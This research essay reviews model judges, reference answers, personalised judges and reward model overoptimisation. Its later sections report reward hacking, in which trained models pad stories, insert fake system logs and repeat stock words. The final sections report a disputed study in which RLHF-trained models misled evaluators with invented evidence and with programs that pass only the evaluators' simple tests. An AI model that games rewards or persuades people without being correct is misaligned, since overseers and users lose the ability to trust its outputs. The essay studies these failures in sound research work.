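Model judges have trouble evaluating answers to questions they can't answer themselves. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 difficult questions with reference answers. They added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark, collected responses from six language models, and had experts mark each response as correct or incorrect. Model judges then had to pick the correct response from pairs in which only one was correct.

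The table shows how well OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with the experts, measured by kappa:

| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Giving GPT-4o an expert's answer nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of question. Giving it its own answer instead made its judgements worse on questions it had got wrong, presumably because it marked down correct responses that differed from its own. Qwen 2.5, a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters, reached 0.78 and 0.63 with the experts' answers, so it judged the hard questions much better than GPT-4o did without them.

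These models are all from 2024, and current models would answer more of the questions correctly. But the same problem could still arise when a newer judge grades work at the limit of its ability, which is where developers most need help.

Each question and its answer took experts about an hour to write and check. Checking an AI-written answer should take less time, and the checked answer works almost as well as a reference. When GPT-4o and four other judges marked single responses to questions that GPT-4o could answer, their average kappa was 0.69 with expert-written answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers that experts had confirmed. It was 0.46 with no reference and only 0.21 with answers that people had altered to be wrong. Developers do need to check their references, since 15 of 40 that GPT-4 had written for the existing benchmark contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

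*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often disregard a reference answer that conflicts with their own. Krumdick and colleagues also saw judges overrule an incorrect reference and grade the response correctly. Disregarding the reference helps in such cases, but it does harm when the judge's own answer is wrong, which is when the judge most needs the reference.

A reference answer changes the question from which response people prefer to which one is correct. This matters little for a question about how to account for a lease, because a user mainly wants the right figure. Krumdick and colleagues deliberately chose questions with clear answers. Even so, three experts with the reference in front of them unanimously judged a response correct or incorrect for only 54% of responses. The researchers left out the 14% with no clear verdict.

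Many open-ended tasks have no correct answer to use as a reference:

- **Many good answers.** An entertaining blog post about a trip to Hawaii, an example that Krumdick and colleagues mention, can take many forms. The same goes for stories, speeches and advertisements.
- **Nobody knows the answer yet.** A research proposal or business plan is good partly if it will work, which nobody can check when judging it.
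- **The answer depends on the user.** The best negotiating strategy for a cautious client may be wrong for one who is willing to risk losing the deal.

The eventual outcome doesn't always provide a reference either. Yang and colleagues note that a strong legal brief can lose because the facts are against the client, and a weak one can win because the law is clearly on the client's side.

An expert can list facts that a research report should contain, but not every good way to select and arrange them. A judge that compares reports with one expert's report may favour reports that resemble it. This could be why references in LongJudgeBench helped judges much more when assessing worked answers than other work.

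### A separate judge for each person

A personal model predicts one person's answer to the original question. Two personal models could be right about both Reader 1 and Reader 2, which no shared model can be. This only helps if people's tastes are stable, and each person has to supply some data.

In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had experts score about 300 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. The experts scored each idea on six criteria, using a rubric that described every score, but their agreement, measured by alpha, was still often close to zero and sometimes negative.

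Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts agreed more about which ideas were in the better half, but the higher number they report doesn't show this. It is the number of ideas on both experts' lists divided by the number on either list. Two experts who each picked half of the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on this measure, compared with 0 for alpha.

The researchers compared three kinds of model judge. One had only the rubric, and its agreement with the experts was close to zero on many criteria. An "aggregate" judge also saw up to nine scores by other experts, while a "personalised" judge saw up to nine by the expert it was trying to imitate. These are the alphas between the experts' scores and those of GPT-5 mini:

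| Criterion | Aggregate judge | Personalised judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Technical validity | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Innovativeness | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Competitive advantage | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Customer need | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Market size | 0.05 | 0.26 |

Personal scores clearly helped on customer need and market size, where experts have to assume who would buy the product. They made little difference on innovativeness and hurt on competitive advantage. The average rose from 0.05 to 0.14, which is still very low.

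Some of the improvement may come from learning how strict an expert is rather than which ideas they prefer. One expert gave an idea 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalised judge also gave it 2, while the aggregate judge gave it 4, even though both judges described the idea in similar terms. If an expert scores every idea two points lower than other experts do, learning this helps a judge predict the expert's scores but not which of two ideas the expert prefers.

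In the main experiments, which used Qwen3 models, personalised judges put an average of 62% of an expert's top half of ideas in their own top half, compared with 58% for aggregate judges and about 50% for random choice. The advantage of personalisation is therefore small when only the order matters. Lin and colleagues also found that experts' scores drift, so an expert's past scores may become a worse guide over time.

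### Personal profiles for long reports

*FrankenReport* is closer to the case of long reports. Its 100 participants rated three drafts of each report section, written with increasing amounts of research, and explained their highest and lowest ratings. Their ratings agreed only moderately. A language model then summarised each person's preferences from up to 10 reports, with one held out for testing. A model used this summary to predict which draft the person would prefer in the held-out report and whether a section needed improvement.

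| Prediction method | Preferred draft | Needs improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the most common answer | 40.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 mini with the personal profile | 64.9% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with the personal profile | 67.6% | 82.0% |

The models with profiles did much better than the majority baseline, but that baseline ignores what the drafts contain. A model without a profile could also read the drafts and identify which was better researched or had a factual error. *FrankenReport* doesn't report results for such a model, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the profiles.

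Another test in *FrankenReport* gives a better idea of how much personal weights help. *FrankenReport* scored each draft automatically on coherence, engagingness, organisation, informativeness and factuality, learned each person's weights for these qualities from topics they had already rated, and used the weights to choose drafts for the next topic. Compared with equal weights for everyone, this raised people's ratings of the chosen drafts by only 0.042 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even this may overstate the value of personal weights, because some of the gain could come from learning that nearly everyone cares more about one quality than another.

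Most participants had rated at most five topics, so more data might help. When the researchers fitted the weights to all of a person's ratings, including those used for the test, the gain was 0.119 points, but it would probably be smaller on new reports. The researchers also list as a limitation that people's preferences may not follow a weighted sum.

For short chatbot responses, a few choices per person may be enough. The personalised reward model in *P-GenRM* (2026) was 60% accurate with one preference pair per user, 65% with two and 73% with three. A fourth pair didn't improve accuracy. If three pairs were also enough for research reports, a user would spend about 36 minutes reading them at the pace Lv and colleagues suggested. But reports can differ in more ways, so three pairs may be too few.

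Developers can't easily pay other people to judge personalised responses on users' behalf. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained annotators agreed only moderately about the quality of such responses, and reward models' scores correlated with the annotators' ratings at only about 0.3. The researchers argue that users should ideally judge the responses themselves.

But a personal model also learns its user's mistakes, such as overlooking false citations. A developer could reduce this problem by setting the weight on accuracy with experts' help and learning personal weights only for matters of taste, such as length and style.

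## What happens when a system is trained to score well on an imperfect reward model?

Training pushes a system toward whatever outputs the reward model scores highest. These can be excellent outputs or bad ones that the reward model overrates, and the mix depends on the kind of errors the reward model makes. A reward model that picks the better of two reports 75% of the time may therefore not be good enough to train with.

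### Random errors

Suppose the true quality of outputs follows a bell curve, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error that varies just as much. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71, and the pairwise accuracy is

½ + arcsin(0.71) / π = 75%

The best of 16 outputs is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical one, and a perfect scorer would always find it. Best-of-16 with the imperfect reward model gains 0.71 × 1.77 = 1.25 standard deviations. So a reward model that gets a quarter of pairs wrong still achieves 71% of the possible gain. The same calculation works for other accuracies:

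| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation with true quality | Gain from best-of-16 | Gain from best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.25 | 2.29 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.68 | 3.08 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.77 | 3.24 |

Even 60% accuracy is useful here, and searching through more outputs never does harm. The scores exaggerate the improvement, because the winning output's score usually includes an error in its favor. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that the real share of the gain in score is the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and error, so half of the gain is real when the two variances are equal.

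### Errors that grow as training continues

Suppose the reward model has learned that longer reports are better, but a report's true quality rises with length only up to a point. Quality is 5 points at 10 pages, 8 at 20, and a maximum of 9 at 30, then falls to 8 at 40 and 0 at 60. If no report in the preference pairs is longer than 30 pages, the reward model gets every pair right. A system trained on its scores could still end up writing 60-page reports with a quality of 0 points.

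Rare but very large errors are just as hard to detect in advance. Suppose a reward model ranks outputs perfectly, except that one output in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a higher score than any normal output. The true quality of these outputs is 3 standard deviations below average. About 0.2% of random pairs contain one, so the reward model's accuracy is 99.8%. The table compares this reward model with the 75% accurate one whose errors are random.

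| Outputs to choose from | Chance that a trick output wins | Average gain, 99.8% accurate with rare large errors | Average gain, 75% accurate with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.69 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.71 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.00 | 2.72 |

The more accurate reward model gives better results in a short search but disastrous ones in a long search. A test set of 500 pairs would contain only about one trick output, so a developer could easily miss the problem.

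### When does more training start to do harm?

Overoptimisation occurs when true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. To measure it, Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and scored the results with the large one.

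The large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed

true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the system's original ones. (It is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n equals log n − (n − 1)/n.) The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve.

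Benign random errors can't produce a fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. The fall was smaller for larger reward models. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely did better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original system, like the one used for InstructGPT, worked no better than stopping training early, though this may depend on the settings.

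*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* estimates how much a developer can gain from a given amount of preference data. In its theoretical model, every output's quality is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons cover at most 2M outputs, so the developer can do no better than pick the best of those. The best of many draws improves very slowly as their number grows, so even in the most favourable case, the limit on the gain rises from 3.9 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons to 5.2 with 300,000.

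Real reward models showed a similar limit, even though they can also score outputs they haven't seen. When the researchers trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on new requests, the highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. (A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.) The theory also implies that the safe amount of optimisation, measured by KL divergence, grows with the logarithm of M, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million would only double it. Here too, another reward model supplied the preferences, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing outputs without training a language model.

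### Longer answers with higher scores

Length is the best-documented example of a systematic error. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained language models on three sets of preferences about short answers (averaging 45 to 236 tokens). Training made the models' answers longer in all three cases. On WebGPT, a set of human choices between answers to general questions, the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens.

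Singhal and colleagues then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in score remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where answers were already close to the length limit and so had less room to grow.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, model judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. The judges may favour length, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave even longer answers, which won only 48% of the time. Training for length must have changed something else about the answers, perhaps making them more descriptive.

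The reward model's reliance on length is hard to remove without removing most of what the model has learned. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent it and might have made it worse.

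### Which reward models train better systems?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, checked which tests of a reward model predict how good a language model trained with it will be. They had nine reward models score 16 responses to each of 8,000 requests. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring response to each request with another response, and trained a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model on the pairs. Users of Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models' answers.

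The best reward model produced a language model that users would prefer to the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement, including the largest, which has 340 billion parameters. The best predictor of success was how often a reward model preferred the response that people chose from a pair, while its accuracy at ranking whole chatbots against each other predicted almost nothing. Among the leading reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce slightly worse results.

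A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories, such as mathematics or difficult requests, predicted users' ratings of the language model trained on it better than its average accuracy did. Frick and colleagues suggest this is because a language model can exploit any weakness during training. Scores on their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, correlated at 0.77 with the users' ratings. Because they tested only nine reward models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The estimate is also probably too high, since they compared many measures on the same nine models.

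Accuracy mattered much less in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025). Suppose a reward model ranks ten reports perfectly but gives them scores between 5.00 and 5.01. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned more than the others, so it has almost nothing to work with. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to reach a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

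(variance of the scores)^(−1/3)

If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The variance is measured over outputs the language model is likely to write, so a reward model that works well for training one language model can work poorly for another.

In their experiments, a reward model again stood in for people. They made a second version of it that ranked every pair identically but gave the outputs scores that were closer together, and they adjusted all reward models to the same scale. Training with this perfectly accurate version was much slower than training with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs correctly. Early on, training with one of the ordinary reward models worked better than training on the true scores. With longer training, though, the ordinary reward models stopped helping sooner, and some began to do harm.

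The two studies are compatible. Frick and colleagues used only the order of the scores to build their training pairs, so the distance between scores hardly mattered. Best-of-n also depends only on the order, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

Razin and colleagues also show that a reward model's accuracy depends on whose outputs it is tested on. A reward model trained on an existing collection of chatbot responses correctly ranked 76% of new pairs from that collection, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it was supposed to train. One trained on that language model's own outputs correctly ranked 63% of pairs from the collection and 66% of the language model's pairs. A reward model's accuracy on existing long reports may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would train a new system to write them.

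### Stories that get worse as their scores rise

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, observed overoptimisation when training a language model with 35 billion parameters to write stories. They used a reward model from *LitBench* that had learned from votes on a Reddit forum. The reward model's score rose throughout training, but the stories' score on a separate creative writing benchmark rose to 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 54.8.

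The researchers also tested a way to correct the reward model during training. Every five steps, a second language model read 32 recent stories with their scores and looked for faults that the reward model seemed to favour. It could then add one fault to a list of penalties. A model judge checked every new story against the list, and each fault cost half a point:

reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of faults found

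By the end of training, the list had included 15 faults, which fall roughly into four groups:

| Group | Faults in the stories |
|---|---|
| Padding | Running well past 2,000 words; repeating the same confrontation; sentimental epilogues; one revelation after another |
| False depth | Dramatic dialogue that contradicts itself; characters who lecture on philosophy; a whole society that exists as a metaphor for one emotion; a line from the request repeated as a refrain |
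| Easy plots | Stakes that grow to cosmic scale; a sceptic won over by one short speech; a hero who founds a worldwide movement; a twist in which a harmful act turns out to have saved lives |
| Plain errors | Garbled text; characters whose names change; fake system logs in the middle of the story |

Several of these look like exaggerated versions of things readers enjoy, such as high stakes and surprising endings. The padding fits the example of the 60-page report. The reward model had learned mostly from much shorter stories, and balancing its training data by length didn't stop the new stories from getting longer.

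Other faults are visible only across many outputs. By the end of training with the reward model alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the request. In a parallel experiment on mental health counselling, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". Neither word makes an individual output bad, so a reward model that scores one output at a time can't detect the repetition, however well it predicts people's choices.

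With the penalties, the stories reached 62.1 on the benchmark and ended at 60.5, although the reward model gave them lower scores. The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the stories on the benchmark, so it may have favoured those without the faults it had identified. Two other model judges confirmed the pattern for the counselling replies, but no people rated the stories or the replies.

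Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model itself by adding about 15,000 preference pairs, aimed at the faults they had found, to the original 30,000. The model's accuracy on test pairs hardly changed (from 78.5% to 78.6%), and the replies again improved and then got worse. Most of the faults were new this time, including replies that were too short rather than padded, such as "Night."

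These stories are long for such experiments, but research reports could be harder to protect. A second language model can recognise a pointless epilogue by reading the story, but it would have to look up the source to recognise a false citation.

### When the human labels are wrong

All the experiments so far treat the preferences behind the reward model as correct. Gao and colleagues point out that people sometimes choose outputs that only appear to be what they want, and that the experiments therefore leave out another source of overoptimisation.

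In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes language models more convincing to people without making the models right more often. In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. The model was rewarded for programs that passed two very simple tests, because evaluators mostly relied on tests like these.

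| Task | Change in how often evaluators approved | Wrong outputs they approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. After training, the arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. The wrong programs were harder to read but passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

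Later work has cast serious doubt on these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The other experiments could still be valid, but the figures in the table are not a reliable estimate of ordinary RLHF's effects.

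Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. If annotators never notice a wrong tax rate on page nine of a report, a system earns nothing by correcting it. If they notice the same error on page one, the system can earn the same reward by correcting it or by moving it to page nine. A more accurate reward model wouldn't change this. Confident writing could also earn the reward, since annotators miss more errors in it.

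Developers could test for this by giving experts unlimited time to fact-check samples of research reports the system wrote before and after training. If annotators preferred the later reports but the experts found as many errors in them as in the earlier ones, the system would have become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.
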